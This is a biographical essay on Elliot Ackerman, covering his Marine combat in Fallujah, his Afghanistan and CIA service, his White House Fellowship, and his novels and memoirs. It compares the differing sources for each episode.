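# Elliot Ackerman: Marine officer, White House Fellow and novelist

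## How did Ackerman become a Marine officer, and what did he do in Fallujah?

Elliot Ackerman (born 1980) is an American novelist, memoirist and journalist. Before he became a writer, he served for eight years, first as a Marine Corps officer and then as a CIA paramilitary officer. As a soldier, he is known mostly for six days in November 2004, when he led a platoon into the Iraqi city of Fallujah and earned the Silver Star.

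Ackerman was a second lieutenant, the lowest officer rank in the Marine Corps, and he commanded a rifle platoon, an infantry unit of about 45 Marines. A lieutenant's second-in-command is the platoon sergeant, an experienced enlisted man. Under them are three squad leaders, who are sergeants or corporals, and each squad is divided into small fire teams. Several platoons make up a company, and several companies make up a battalion. Ackerman led First Platoon of Alpha Company in the First Battalion, Eighth Marines (1/8 for short).

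The Silver Star is the third-highest American award for valor in combat. *1/8 Marine awarded Silver Star* (Espinosa, 2007), the Marine Corps's report of Ackerman's award, stated that only 69 Marines had received one since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began. Ackerman later earned the lower-ranking Bronze Star for Valor in Afghanistan. The Purple Heart goes to anyone the enemy wounds or kills, so it implies no judgment of conduct.

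### Tufts, MIT and Quantico

Ackerman told The Rumpus (2015) that he decided to join the Marines in 1998, three years before the September 11 attacks. The reason he gives goes back to London, where he spent most of his childhood. *The Opposite of Fear*, Michael Blanding's 2007 feature in Tufts Magazine, contains his fullest explanation. As a teenager, Ackerman skateboarded beside the Thames with working-class boys who struck him as bright but who expected to end up in their fathers' shops. He was the only one who could plan on doing whatever he liked, which he attributed partly to being American. He later came to see enlisted men as the same kind of boys. He thought that they ran the greatest risk and that someone who had enjoyed every advantage ought to lead them.

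He made a similar argument to the photographer Brandon Stanton, whose interview provided the material for Business Insider's *A former Marine officer retells his journey from 'fortunate son' to hero* (2016), saying that in Vietnam the best-educated had stayed away, standards had dropped, and men had died of bad decisions. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Q&A* (2019), he explained that he had joined to serve his country, not because he agreed with any set of US policies. All these statements date from after the battle, and they probably don't fully explain why he joined. In a 2021 radio interview, Fresh Air's *A Marine veteran says the contradictions of war can make you feel insane*, he described a fascination with war that he thought was hardwired into him. Tufts Magazine also portrays him as a young officer who badly wanted to see combat.

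Ackerman could not do a single pull-up when he began exercising daily, but a year later he won a place at the Naval Academy. He went to Tufts University, near Boston, instead because he wanted to study history. Tufts had no Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) program, which trains American students for a commission while they take a degree, so he commuted to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for it. He also entered a joint program with the Fletcher School, Tufts's graduate school of international affairs. He completed his bachelor's and master's degrees in five years, at 23, as he recalled in The Fletcher School's *Elliot Ackerman Explains How War and Humor Shaped Sheepdogs* (2025). He received both degrees in 2003.

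His master's thesis was about the British use of indigenous troops. Blanding called the subject prophetic in 2007, when American forces were relying on Iraqi troops. It looks even more prophetic now, because Ackerman later spent his whole time in Afghanistan advising Afghan units.

The summer before his last year at Tufts, Ackerman attended the Marines' Amphibious Reconnaissance School, where he spent 12 to 14 hours a day in the field and sent coded radio messages on an hour or two of sleep. After graduation he trained at Quantico, the Marine base in Virginia, and came first in a class of 220. The ranking comes from Tufts Magazine, not an official record, but it fits what Major Phil Zeman, one of his ROTC instructors, told the magazine about his ability. A senior officer advised him to skip Iraq, saying only peacekeeping would be left there, and to join a rapid deployment force on the West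 Coast. Ackerman chose 1/8, at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, because it was due to go to Iraq the following year.

### The battle, 10–15 November 2004

The forecast of peacekeeping soon proved wrong. In March 2004, Iraqis in Fallujah, a city of more than 300,000 people, killed four American contractors and hung their bodies from a bridge. The Marines attacked the city but stopped when pictures of dead and maimed civilians filled the news. Insurgents held the city through the summer.

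Ackerman had two months to train his platoon before it left for Iraq. Sergeant Adam Banotai, who led his first squad, did not think much of him. Banotai had already fought in Iraq and told his men to ignore the new lieutenant's marching orders. Ackerman took him aside and quietly corrected him. Banotai changed his mind at the platoon's first skirmish, when Ackerman handled the evacuation of a wounded man and left Banotai to run the fight. Banotai's early doubts matter because he is the main witness to what followed, apart from Ackerman himself.

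The second assault was far larger. Thomas Brennan, who fought in Alpha Company's third platoon and later became a journalist, wrote in The War Horse that nearly 13,000 American, British and Iraqi troops attacked more than 4,000 insurgents. Two other companies of 1/8 opened a way into the city on 8 and 9 November. Alpha Company was to pass through them and take the government complex in the center, where commanders expected the heaviest resistance.

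The Marines set off at four in the morning on 10 November and found the complex silent. First Platoon occupied two six-story buildings on the southern side. Then machine guns fired from across the street, and Ackerman called in artillery. In training, Marines could not call in shells closer than 400 meters. He asked for them at under 100, and several landed within 50, blowing out windows and throwing shrapnel at his own men. He radioed Dan Malcom, a friend who commanded the company's weapons platoon, to correct the fire. Malcom had gone into the open to see, and a bullet killed him.

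Accounts differ on whether the correction got through. In Tufts Magazine, Ackerman shouts into the radio and hears nothing back. In The Spectator's *Blood! Blood! Blood!* (2024), a BBC reporter who was with the battalion and had left the same roof minutes earlier writes that Malcom made the call and fell in the doorway as he ran back. Ackerman still wears a wristband with Malcom's name on it, though Malcom was not in his platoon. Bookreporter's review *Places and Names* (2019) mistakenly lists Malcom among the platoon's dead.

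That night the company commander, Aaron Cunningham, sent First Platoon ahead to seize a triangle of buildings south of the complex. The insurgents had no night-vision equipment, so a platoon could move in before dawn and set up a base for the next day's advance. An aircraft fired on the objective beforehand to clear it, but the building collapsed, and Ackerman arrived to find rubble that nobody could defend. Instead of going back, he went on about 250 meters and took over a shop, cut off from the rest of the company. He admitted to Espinosa that this was "a little bit deeper than it probably would have been prudent to do."

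The Marines called the shop the Candy Store. Banotai remembered it as a former butcher's shop that stank of pig guts, which would make the name a joke. But Ackerman told Stanton that it was full of chips and soda and that his hungry men were delighted.

At daybreak on 11 November they saw insurgents in the street a few dozen meters away and opened fire. The insurgents took several hours to work out where the shots were coming from, then fired on the shop from all sides. One bullet hit the helmet of the platoon sergeant, Michael Cauthon, and knocked him out. The next tore the femoral artery of a machine gunner, Lance Corporal Matthew Brown, who needed help quickly.

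An amphibious assault vehicle, a tracked armored carrier, came up the street to evacuate the wounded, but a rocket-propelled grenade hit its fuel tank and set it on fire. Another platoon commander then drove up in a lightly armored humvee but could not find the shop. Banotai fired a smoke grenade and ran outside to wave him down, and Ackerman followed. The humvee took away seven wounded men, and Brown lived. In the official citation, which Military Times reproduces in full, the vehicles that could not find the position were amphibious tractors, and Banotai does not appear. Espinosa followed the citation closely. Ackerman did flag down an amphibious vehicle later that day, so the citation may well combine two rescues.

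By now the insurgents had the shop's only doorway covered, and the rest of the company had caught up and was moving south. Cunningham ordered the platoon to move too. Ackerman told Stanton that he yelled into the radio that they would probably die if they left, and that he yelled for so long he lost his voice for four days. He asked his combat engineer whether he could blow a hole in the opposite wall, and the engineer thought he could. Ackerman was not sure the building would survive the blast, so he packed his men into the west end of the shop. The charge opened a six-foot hole, and they ran out through it.

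The company continued down two parallel alleys, with First Platoon leading in one of them. Bullets, rocket fragments and the blast from the Marines' own tanks brought down so many men that Ackerman made 13 calls for evacuation in quick succession. The citation lists four medical evacuations for the whole battle. Both numbers may be right, since one vehicle could carry several casualties.

When Cunningham ordered a halt, Ackerman learned that a team under Corporal William Long was stuck in a building behind them with a wounded man, trading shots up a stairway with insurgents on the roof. He and Lance Corporal Carmine Castelli ran into the crossfire to stop a passing assault vehicle, and its guns covered Long's team while they escaped. Banotai singled this out as the moment when Ackerman saved a lot of lives, but the citation does not clearly mention it.

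Much of the citation describes what happened next on a rooftop. When rockets began to hit the roof of the house where the platoon had regrouped, Ackerman ordered everyone down to the windows but stayed up there himself because he needed the view to direct tanks and mortars. Wherever he saw a muzzle flash, he fired tracer rounds, which glow in flight, from an M240G machine gun to show the tanks where to aim. The citation describes him doing this alone, but in Tufts Magazine's account, the gunner, Corporal Ramon Bejarano, refuses to give up the gun when Ackerman tries to take over, and the two men take turns for two hours.

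Over the next two days the platoon moved forward in the dark and ambushed insurgents each morning. On the fifth day (14 November, counting from the 10th) it was again ahead of the other platoons, which had stopped to deal with weapons caches. Ackerman chose a row of three buildings as a base for the company, and insurgents on the first roof opened fire at point-blank range. His men broke in and cleared the rooms with grenades. Staff Sergeant Ricardo Sebastian, Cauthon's replacement, kicked in a door, and a man waiting behind it shot him twice. Another Marine was shot through both legs. While Ackerman was helping to drag the two of them to a vehicle, an insurgent overhead dropped a grenade at its open bay. The grenade missed and fell between the vehicle and the wall where he stood, and fragments lodged in his lower back. A corpsman, the Marines' equivalent of a medic, bandaged him. Minutes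 later he was back on the roof for a firefight that lasted several hours.

Retellings often place this wound at the Candy Store. Business Insider and The Spectator both say Ackerman kept fighting with shrapnel in him during the siege there. The confusion may have started with the citation, which mentions his wounds in a phrase about the whole battle and doesn't date them. Tufts Magazine gives a day, a place and a cause, and Ackerman confirmed the grenade on Fresh Air, so the fifth day is better supported.

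The platoon reached open desert the next day, which matches the citation's end date of 15 November. It then spent two more weeks searching houses. Ackerman's men began calling in bulldozers to attack buildings they would otherwise have had to storm, and he told Tufts Magazine that he had no misgivings about the destruction. Brennan's platoon did the same. Brennan cheered when a bulldozer crushed a house with insurgents inside, and he writes in The War Horse that he still hears them scream. He also gives an estimate of 700 civilian deaths for the whole battle, but the BBC reporter in The Spectator says almost no civilians were left in the city.

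### Counting the casualties

None of Ackerman's men died. The other figures vary with the teller.

| Account | Men in the platoon | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Tufts Magazine, 2007 | 46 | 21 casualties by the end of the rooftop fight |
| Business Insider, 2016 | 45 | 25 wounded |
| Fresh Air, 2021 | 46 | 21 men left after four days |
| The Spectator, 2024 | 46 | 25 wounded after twelve hours of siege |

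Forty-six minus 25 is 21, so it is quite possible that Blanding mistook the number of men still in action for the number hurt, and that 25 is correct. The figure of 45 may leave out Ackerman himself, though no account explains it.

According to the 2007 account, half the platoon needed evacuation, the highest rate of any platoon in the engagement. Ackerman said that only six of his Marines did not receive Purple Hearts, which means about forty did. The two figures are consistent because a wounded Marine treated on the spot by a corpsman, as Ackerman was, still qualifies for the medal. A remark in Bookreporter says that planners forecast 70 percent casualties for his unit and that this was too low. For the platoon, that is true only if casualties are counted by Purple Hearts rather than evacuations.

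Ackerman put the absence of deaths down to luck, but Banotai thought they would have lost at least one man under another lieutenant. Captain Doug Krugman, the company's second-in-command, praised Ackerman's bravery and said the platoon ran into large numbers of insurgents wherever he and Cunningham put it. Tufts Magazine credits the push down the alley with breaking the resistance in the center of the city, but it names no source and, as an alumni magazine, is not neutral. Michigan Public's *I Write To Understand What I Think* (2019) relates that two weeks into the fighting, Cunningham called Ackerman both the luckiest and the unluckiest lieutenant he had ever met, because he had gone straight into the Marines' biggest battle in decades and everything afterwards would seem inconsequential.

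### The medal and the 2019 essay

Brigadier General Charles Gurganus presented Ackerman with the Silver Star on 12 January 2007. Ackerman, by then a first lieutenant, told Espinosa that the medal represented what he had seen everyone doing. Espinosa's report mistakenly calls him a native of Washington, D.C. He finished high school there but was born in Los Angeles.

Such a medal requires two documents. The summary of action is a long, detailed narrative that makes the case for the award, and the citation is the page or less that somebody reads aloud at the ceremony. Ackerman, who had written up Marines for medals himself, explained the difference on Fresh Air. But the program's host, Terry Gross, introduced lines from the summary of action as his citation, including the often-quoted one about leadership "beyond expectations", and Bookreporter makes the same mistake. The phrase is not in the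 citation that Military Times prints.

In May 2019 Ackerman published an essay in *The New York Times* that sets his own memories beside the award recommendation. A chapter with the same structure, "A Summary of Action", closes his memoir *Places and Names*, which came out that June. He added it after his editor, Scott Moyers, pointed out that the finished book never dealt with the Silver Star. Ackerman had always felt that the stilted official text left out things he would have liked his own father to know, and he decided to use the document to write about them. This material is weaker evidence for the order of events than the 2007 feature, because it came fifteen years after the battle and he told Gross that he still has trouble placing the most intense fighting on a timeline.

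According to the recommendation, the platoon took casualties without the slightest loss of motivation or professionalism. In a passage he read on Fresh Air, Ackerman follows this claim with an account of a Marine who broke down four days into the battle. The man cried in front of the others and said he thought of his daughter every time he entered a house. Twenty minutes later Ackerman loaded him into a vehicle with the wounded. Another Marine in the platoon, married to the sister of the man's wife, said he would never speak to him again. Ackerman told Gross that the textbook answer was to gather the platoon and explain that the man was a casualty like any other. He decided against it because he did not think it was his job to tell his men how to feel. He also felt let down, since the man was one of his few remaining junior leaders.

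The recommendation also treats the number of enemy dead as an achievement. Ackerman pairs this with the question strangers ask him, whether he ever killed anyone, and recalls that the first person to ask was a six-year-old cousin. He told Tufts Now (2019) that such medals come only when everything has gone wrong, and that the day they honor can be both the one a person is proudest of and the one they regret most. His memoir describes a mortar strike he called in on a group of insurgents, who lay in the street afterwards like wet rags. It felt to him more like murder than the rest because, he told Gross, it was premeditated. He had watched the insurgents for a long time and knew they could not see him.

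## What did he do in Afghanistan, at the CIA and in Washington?

Ackerman spent about eight years at war, but only roughly the first six as a Marine. Profiles often credit him with eight years and five tours in the Marine Corps.

According to the biography that the White House (2012) issued when he became a White House Fellow, Ackerman served as a Marine infantry officer, then as a special operations officer, and later as a paramilitary case officer, a CIA officer who works with armed local forces. The "eight years" in that biography cover all three jobs. A friend writing in TIME gives the same order and says he served in the CIA's Ground Branch, which handles the agency's paramilitary work on land.

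Ackerman finished at Tufts in 2003 and left the Marine Corps in 2009, according to Linehan (2017), in *A Silver Star-Recipient Talks About Returning To The Middle East*. He left the war in 2011, after eight years of near-constant deployment, according to the Washington Independent Review of Books' *The Fifth Act*. The eight years fit these dates only if they include his time at the CIA.

Some sources confuse Ackerman's Marine service with his CIA work. A photo caption from Michigan Public (2022) describes him as deployed "as a Marine to Afghanistan from 2008 to 2011", which counts his CIA work as Marine service. Even Ackerman's own web page for *The Fifth Act*, his 2022 memoir, dates his departure from "the American military" to ten years earlier, which is closer to the end of his CIA work than to his exit from the Marines.

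It is unclear whether all five tours were with the Marines. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that they were, while the White House mentioned only "multiple deployments". Three date from his Marine years: Fallujah, a second deployment with 1/8, and Afghanistan in 2008. If five is the full total, the other two were probably for the CIA, but that is a guess.

### From New Orleans to Afghanistan

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, nine months after Fallujah. Ackerman led a platoon of 75 in the relief effort, well over one and a half times the size of the one he had led in battle.

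He then deployed with 1/8 a second time and was still a first lieutenant in the battalion when he received the Silver Star in January 2007. Espinosa, who reported the ceremony, belonged to the 24th Marine Expeditionary Unit, which operates from Navy ships, so the battalion had probably been serving as that unit's infantry. This may be why the White House listed "the Middle East" as a destination separate from Iraq and Afghanistan.

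Ackerman next joined Marine special operations. The Marine Corps had created its special operations command only in 2006. The command's basic unit, the Marine special operations team, conducts raids and advises local forces. In 2008 Ackerman's team of fourteen Marines were the main combat advisers to a 700-man Afghan commando battalion, whose task was to capture senior Taliban leaders.

Ackerman told Linehan that he had been party to "very heavy-handed raids" in Iraq and Afghanistan. Afterwards, he and other Marines would admit that if foreign troops did the same in the United States, they too would plant bombs and shoot at the troops. He did not think this excused the insurgents, and he said that nobody in a war is blameless.

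### The Bronze Star for Valor

Ackerman earned his second decoration for bravery on this tour. Business Insider reports that he earned it in 2008 while leading his special operations team in Afghanistan, but does not describe the action. The White House listed the medal without a date or a reason.

In a more specific and widely repeated account, Ackerman earned the Bronze Star for leading his team through an ambush in Herat Province, in western Afghanistan, in which a Special Forces soldier died. This may well be true, but the two articles usually cited for it, Business Insider's and Linehan's, mention neither Herat nor an ambush. The Silver Star has a published citation. Until a similar document turns up for the Bronze Star, it is safest to say that Ackerman earned it with his team in Afghanistan in 2008.

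There is no positive evidence that the Herat story refers to the fight at Shewan, the best-known episode of the same tour. Shewan is in Farah, the province south of Herat, and the man who died there was a Marine, whereas "Special Forces" properly means the Army's Green Berets. Journalists do use the term loosely, so the Herat story could still be a garbled version of Shewan.

### Shewan

Farah borders Iran, and Shewan was dangerous for Americans in 2008. *'We Slaughtered Them All'* (Rocke, 2022) describes a patrol by a different Marine battalion on 21 July that year. An MRAP, a heavy armored truck designed to survive mines, led the patrol. A rocket-propelled grenade went through its hull and took off the gunner's leg below the knee.

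Ackerman's own experience there was also in 2008, according to Marine Corps Times' *A year after Afghanistan's fall, a Marine veteran reflects on collapse* (2022). According to Tufts Now, his convoy was leaving a village when an improvised bomb hit one of the vehicles and killed a Marine in its crew. The rest of the convoy retreated under heavy fire without the body.

A superior officer far from the scene then ordered Ackerman to go back and get the body. Ackerman thought that more of his men would die in the attempt and that it would fail anyway, so he did not go. Another unit with better vehicles later brought the dead man out.

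According to Tufts Now, Ackerman "deflected" the order. The verb matters because an officer who openly refuses a lawful order can face a court-martial, while the legal position of one who stalls or argues until the moment passes is less clear. The order also had the support of a powerful custom: Marines are taught to leave nobody behind, including the dead, and each goes into a fight trusting the others to do the same.

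The eventual recovery supports Ackerman's view that his own vehicles were unsuitable for the job. It does not prove that he was right about the casualties, since the second unit went in later and with different equipment. The outcome did not settle the matter for Ackerman, who told Tufts Now that he had "really struggled" with whether he had lived up to the rule.

The story rests on his own account, which he wrote fourteen years later. In an extract from the memoir, which the military news site Task & Purpose published as *A new memoir from a decorated Marine Raider*, he said that the decision had haunted him and that he had never written about it before. The fall of Kabul in 2021, when Americans were leaving their Afghan allies behind, brought it back to him. The Modern War Institute's *Elliot Ackerman, The Fifth Act*, a largely favorable review, suggests that maps of Farah would have helped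 readers judge the scale of these operations. Tufts Now calls the men with him infantry, but the Modern War Institute correctly says he led a special operations team.

### Shkin and targeted killing

Ackerman left the Marines as a captain and went to the CIA, where he had a friend named Jack, whose surname he does not give. They had met in 2002 at the Amphibious Reconnaissance School. Jack was a first lieutenant about to take over an elite reconnaissance platoon, and Ackerman, still a student, had to call him "sir". Jack later made his career at the CIA and helped Ackerman in both the Marines and the agency. Jack spent so long around Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, that a local tribe, the Musa Khel, made him a member.

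The CIA sent Ackerman to Shkin, a mud-walled firebase in Paktika Province, on the Pakistani border. He advised a Counter Terrorism Pursuit Team there, one of the CIA-backed Afghan units that hunted Taliban and al-Qaeda figures near the border. People called Shkin "the end of the line", and Ackerman writes that it was the most southeastern outpost in the country.

Part of the work was targeted killing, in which the United States selects a person and sends an aircraft or a team to kill him. The Obama administration relied more on this tactic as it withdrew conventional troops. This was difficult for Ackerman because Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, forbids anyone working for the US government to take part in assassination. In *The Fifth Act*, he writes that most of the people planning and carrying out the killings felt they were violating the order.

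Government lawyers answered that killing an enemy commander in an armed conflict is an act of war and therefore not assassination. Ackerman is describing what it was like to do, on a large scale, something he and his colleagues had sworn not to do, and his objection doesn't depend on the lawyers being wrong.

He also objects to the secrecy. Afghans and Pakistanis in the border areas lived with the strikes every day and knew who was behind them, so classification hid the program mainly from Americans. He calls it "a secret we kept from ourselves." This seems to me the stronger of his two complaints, because it holds even if every strike was lawful.

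In one case from Shkin, the Americans bombed a group of Taliban to kill a commander named Nazir. Four men died, but nobody could tell from the overhead pictures whether Nazir was one of them. He was not, and the Americans got him only after an Afghan informant, whom they did not always trust, showed them where he lived.

Ackerman tells this story through a retired Marine helicopter pilot nicknamed Dutch, whom he ran into at a New York hotel in 2016. They had last seen each other in Afghanistan five years before, which is further evidence that Ackerman was still there in 2011.

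### Leaving the war

Ackerman was uneasy about the killings, but the reason he gives for leaving the CIA is that he had had enough of the war. A war that never ends, he writes, is one that "you must chose [sic] to leave". Each veteran had to decide alone that it was over, which he compares to thousands of people making separate peace deals with their own consciences.

Ackerman later told Task & Purpose that the United States never understood, in any year from 2001 to 2021, what winning in Afghanistan meant. He also told Tufts Now that by the time he turned 30, in 2010, he probably had as many dead friends as the average 85-year-old.

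Ackerman's decision to quit nearly ended another friendship. Jack had expected them to keep working together in Afghanistan, and the two fell out. Ackerman writes that he felt sick and that leaving meant betraying his best friend. They were on speaking terms again by 2021, but Ackerman was still not sure that Jack had forgiven him.

### Americans Elect

In July 2011 Ackerman went on NPR to explain his civilian job as chief operating officer of Americans Elect. His father, the businessman Peter Ackerman, had founded the organization to open up the 2012 presidential election.

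American parties choose their candidates in state primaries and caucuses. Anyone who runs outside the two main parties must qualify for the ballot separately in each state, which is slow and expensive. Americans Elect planned to secure places on the ballot first and then find a ticket to fill them. Registered voters would sign up on its website, propose candidates and choose among them in a national online primary. The winner would then choose a running mate from a different party.

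Americans Elect qualified for the ballot in more than two dozen states but never nominated a candidate. To enter its primary, candidates needed a minimum number of online supporters spread over several states, and none of them reached it. The organization called off the primary in May 2012.

The White House did not mention this when it described Ackerman's job that September. It still listed him as chief operating officer, and it called Americans Elect "an initiative that offers a nonpartisan platform" for people seeking office.

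### The White House Fellowship

President Lyndon Johnson created the White House Fellows program in 1964 to give promising Americans direct experience of the federal government at a high level. Fellows spend a year working with senior officials, attend an education program on policy and leadership, and do community service around Washington. A presidential commission selects them through a highly competitive process. According to the White House, the commission looks for professional achievement, signs of leadership and a proven commitment to public service, and fellows must be able to contribute at senior levels of government.

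The commission announced Ackerman's class on 4 September 2012, when he was 32. Six of its fifteen members, including Ackerman, had served in uniform. His classmates included Chris Domencic, a Navy SEAL with four deployments to Afghanistan, and Missy Ryan, a Reuters journalist who had covered American policy there. The class also included doctors, a computer scientist and the founder of a public service program for cities.

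Some profiles say that Ackerman served in the Obama administration, which is true in the sense that he worked in the federal government while Obama was president. But the fellowship is nonpartisan and implies no political allegiance. The White House announcement did not say which office any of the fifteen fellows would join, so it is unclear where Ackerman spent the year. His biography in the announcement shows that he was already publishing in *Politico*, the *Marine Corps Gazette* and an academic journal of strategy.

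## How did he turn his wars into journalism, novels and memoirs?

Ackerman was 31 and leaving the CIA when he decided to try writing, and he told The Rumpus that he began the next day. He first wrote a scene from Fallujah, in which a battered platoon nears the southern edge of the city and wonders how it will go back for the insurgents it bypassed. He was trying to write about what had troubled him as an officer, that a lieutenant has to make his men love one another and then send them to be hurt because the mission comes first. He then wrote a novel about Afghans, mostly during his White House Fellowship. By the time it came out in 2015, he was living in Turkey and reporting on another war.

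### Reporting on Syria

The Syrian war grew out of 2011 protests against President Bashar al-Assad. Ackerman got close to it through a small research firm that acquaintances had started on the Turkish side of the border to bid for aid organizations' contracts inside Syria. He helped with the research, drove the car and fetched the milk. He began covering the war from Istanbul in 2013, according to *Elliot Ackerman*, a short Literary Arts biography.

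*The Fourth War* (Ackerman, 2014), an early piece for The Daily Beast, describes Ackerman's lunch with Abu Hassar, who had fought on the other side in Iraq. From 2005 to 2008, Abu Hassar smuggled weapons and fighters from Syria into Iraq for al-Qaeda. Assad's secret police then held him for three years, mostly in solitary confinement. He got out in 2011, when Assad emptied the prisons of jihadists. Ackerman thought Assad wanted the jihadists to fight him, since a regime at war with jihadists would find more sympathy abroad than one at war with democrats. Abed, the interpreter at the lunch, was one of the democrats opposing Assad. He and Ackerman had agreed to tell Abu Hassar that Ackerman had been in Iraq as a journalist.

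They kept up the lie until Abu Hassar began to talk about the men he had trained. He said he would have given any of them the last of his water if they had asked. Abed said the activists had felt the same way about one another, and he suggested telling the truth. When Abu Hassar heard that Ackerman had been a Marine captain, he emptied his bottle into a glass and gave it to Ackerman.

Later Abed left the table, and Ackerman and Abu Hassar had no common language. Ackerman drew the Euphrates in his notebook. Abu Hassar added the Iraqi border, and they took turns writing down the towns where they had been, with dates. Ackerman wrote September 2004 for Al-Qaim, on the border, and Abu Hassar wrote June 2005. Nearly all the places matched, but none of the dates did.

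The long speeches in the piece are weaker evidence than the map, because they came through an interpreter and Ackerman admits he wasn't taking notes for part of the conversation. Abu Hassar lived in a refugee camp, but the meal took place at a café in the nearby town of Akçakale. The Daily Beast's subheading and Penguin's description of the resulting memoir both wrongly place it in a camp.

Ackerman found it funny when people began calling him a journalist. He told The Rumpus that his articles tended to start in some place and move on to whatever it reminded him of, and that he was gathering material for fiction, as Graham Greene and Hemingway had done. He also did more conventional work. The Daily Beast's *Elliot Ackerman* page lists a September 2014 report from the border on the rise of the Islamic State and an August CNN appearance in which he explained why airstrikes were not a strategy.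 Literary Arts lists *The New Yorker*, *The Atlantic*, *The New Republic* and *The New York Times Magazine* among his other outlets. WGBH's *Elliot Ackerman* also includes *Esquire* and calls him a contributing opinion writer for *The New York Times*.

### *Green on Blue* (2015)

Ackerman's first novel, *Green on Blue*, published by Scribner, takes its title from American military slang for an attack in which an Afghan soldier turns on US troops. Blue stands for the Americans and green for their Afghan allies. Ackerman also meant the title as a metaphor for what happens when everything a man has fought for comes back to destroy him.

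The narrator is Aziz, a village boy from Paktika Province whose parents die in an attack. A bomb in a bazaar then maims his older brother, Ali. Aziz can pay for Ali's hospital care only by joining the Special Lashkar, an American-funded militia, and he means to take revenge on Gazan, the commander he holds responsible. He is following two ideas from the Pashtun code, *nang* (honor) and *badal* (the revenge that restores it). But his own commander, Sabir, has no interest in winning. Sabir explains that if Gazan made peace, the Americans would stop needing the militia, and its men would have nothing to live on.

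In *Green on Blue*, Ackerman wanted to start with an act that readers find contemptible, an Afghan shooting the American who trained him, and trace it back until they could see why Aziz had no other choice. He drew the setting from his time as an adviser at Shkin. He dedicated the book to two Afghan soldiers, "Ali and Big Cheese", and called it a last act of friendship to men he never expected to hear from again.

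Ackerman himself was nervous about whether an American should write the novel in an Afghan's voice. In early drafts Aziz told his story to an American listener, as Ackerman explained in Vice's *Exploring the War on Terror Through the Eyes of a Young Afghani*. He cut the listener after realizing he had included him out of fear. He defended his choice of narrator by arguing that books about the war treated Afghans as props, and he told HuffPost (2015) that all art was "an empathetic act."

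*The Wild, Wild East* (2015), a review in Acolytes of War by a man who had also advised Afghan troops in the east of the country, anticipates the charge of "literary imperialism" and rejects it. The reviewer found Aziz plausible and the book's account of local feuds true to what he had seen, though in a couple of places he thought Aziz sounded like a graduate of an American writing program. The A.V. Club's *A veteran considers an Afghan soldier's perspective on war* is much harsher. Its reviewer thought the voice thin and unsure, as if Ackerman were afraid of offending somebody, and complained that Aziz gets over his parents' deaths in a few lines. Neither reviewer thinks Ackerman was wrong to write from an Afghan's perspective, and they disagree mainly about how well he did it. The Afghan-born novelist Khaled Hosseini, who read the manuscript, found its world convincing.

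In 2022, *The New York Times* had Ackerman review a story collection by the Afghan American writer Jamil Jan Kochai. Gawker's *NYT Enlists Former Marine for Short, Weird Book Review* quotes his main complaints: that Kochai's Americans were "broadly painted imperialists", that his Taliban were thinly drawn, and that he had made a fighter pilot a second lieutenant, when pilot training takes too long for one to still hold that rank. The New Arab's *The Haunting of Hajji Hotak and the breathlessness of Jamil Jan Kochai* (2022) called Ackerman's review racist and objected to the choice of a former Marine to write it.

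Ackerman may well have been right about the pilot, but his complaint about caricature is hard to reconcile with his earlier comments to Vice. He said he had made Mr. Jack, the only American in *Green on Blue*, a caricature on purpose, because Aziz would have seen him that way and because other authors did the same to Afghans. Kochai could have offered the same defense.

### *Dark at the Crossing* (2017)

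Ackerman's second novel, published by Knopf, is written in the third person. Haris Abadi, an Iraqi who once interpreted for the US military and is now an American citizen, travels to Turkey to join the Free Syrian Army against Assad. Guards turn him back at the border, and thieves take his passport and money. A Syrian couple, Amir and Daphne, take him in. Amir was a revolutionary but has given up on the cause, while Daphne wants to go back to Syria in case their daughter is still alive.

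Haris has to work out whether he cares about a free Syria or is only looking for a cause to replace the one he served in Iraq. Ackerman had seen the same confusion in the exiled activists he knew in Turkey, who would tell him they wished they had left Assad alone and later insist that America support the rebels. At the lunch in Akçakale, Abed said outright that he regretted the revolution.

Publishers Weekly's *2017 National Book Award Shortlists* (2017) lists the novel among the five finalists for the National Book Foundation's fiction award, which went to Jesmyn Ward's *Sing, Unburied, Sing*. *Library Journal* gave Ackerman's book a starred review and called it "stunningly realistic", according to its publisher, Knopf Doubleday. Publishers quote only praise, so the shortlist is better evidence of what other writers thought of the book.

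### *Places and Names* (2019)

This memoir, published by Penguin Press, is a set of linked essays that move between Ackerman's deployments and his travels around Syria. The last essay is his annotated award recommendation. The book draws mainly on his articles, including the one about his lunch with Abu Hassar. *On the Syrian Border, 2015*, an extract published by Literary Hub, describes his return to Akçakale in the summer of 2015, just after Kurdish and Free Syrian Army fighters had captured the Syrian side of the crossing. The Islamic State had begun moving fighters through the crossing at about the time of the lunch.

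Ackerman wanted to know whether men who had fought each other could share the bond each had with his own side. He told Abu Hassar that he had thought the Iraq war a bad idea and fought anyway. He did not regret the choice, but perhaps regretted being asked to make it. Abu Hassar answered that his own decision was the same, because as an Arab and a Muslim he was defending his country too.

In its introduction to the extract, The Daily Beast quoted an early reviewer who thought this perhaps the finest writing to come out of the two wars. But I think the likeness between the two men can hide a good deal. Abu Hassar tells a story about driving six men in suicide vests to Damascus and calls them "good men". Ackerman records his confusion, but the conversation moves on to Abu Hassar's fear of prison without mentioning the people such men killed.

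### *The Fifth Act* (2022) and the Kabul evacuation

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, Ackerman was about to take his family on holiday to Italy. Veterans and journalists were trying to get Afghans who had worked with the United States onto flights, and many of them called him. Donors paid for chartered planes. The hard part was getting people through the crowds and locked gates at the airport.

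The first convoy left five days after the city fell. Nick, a journalist, had arranged four minibuses for 109 people, including interpreters, activists and reporters. Another journalist had negotiated their passage through the Taliban checkpoints. Ackerman handled the American side, particularly an entrance marked on maps as the Unnamed Gate. According to Ackerman, Afghan paramilitaries were guarding it, and Jack, the old friend he had fallen out with when he quit the CIA, ran the agency program that paid them.

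Ackerman spent the morning trying to reach Jack, who told him, "I'll see what I can do." That afternoon the US embassy warned of an imminent attack on the airport. Ackerman and Nick thought about waiting until the next day but worried that the Taliban might not let the buses through then. The passengers boarded at the Serena Hotel in the early hours, while Ackerman followed them on his phone from a hotel room in Rome. The passengers included the parents and two sisters of Ali, Ackerman's interpreter at Shkin, who was waiting for news in Texas. With Jack's help, all 109 got into the airport and onto their flight.

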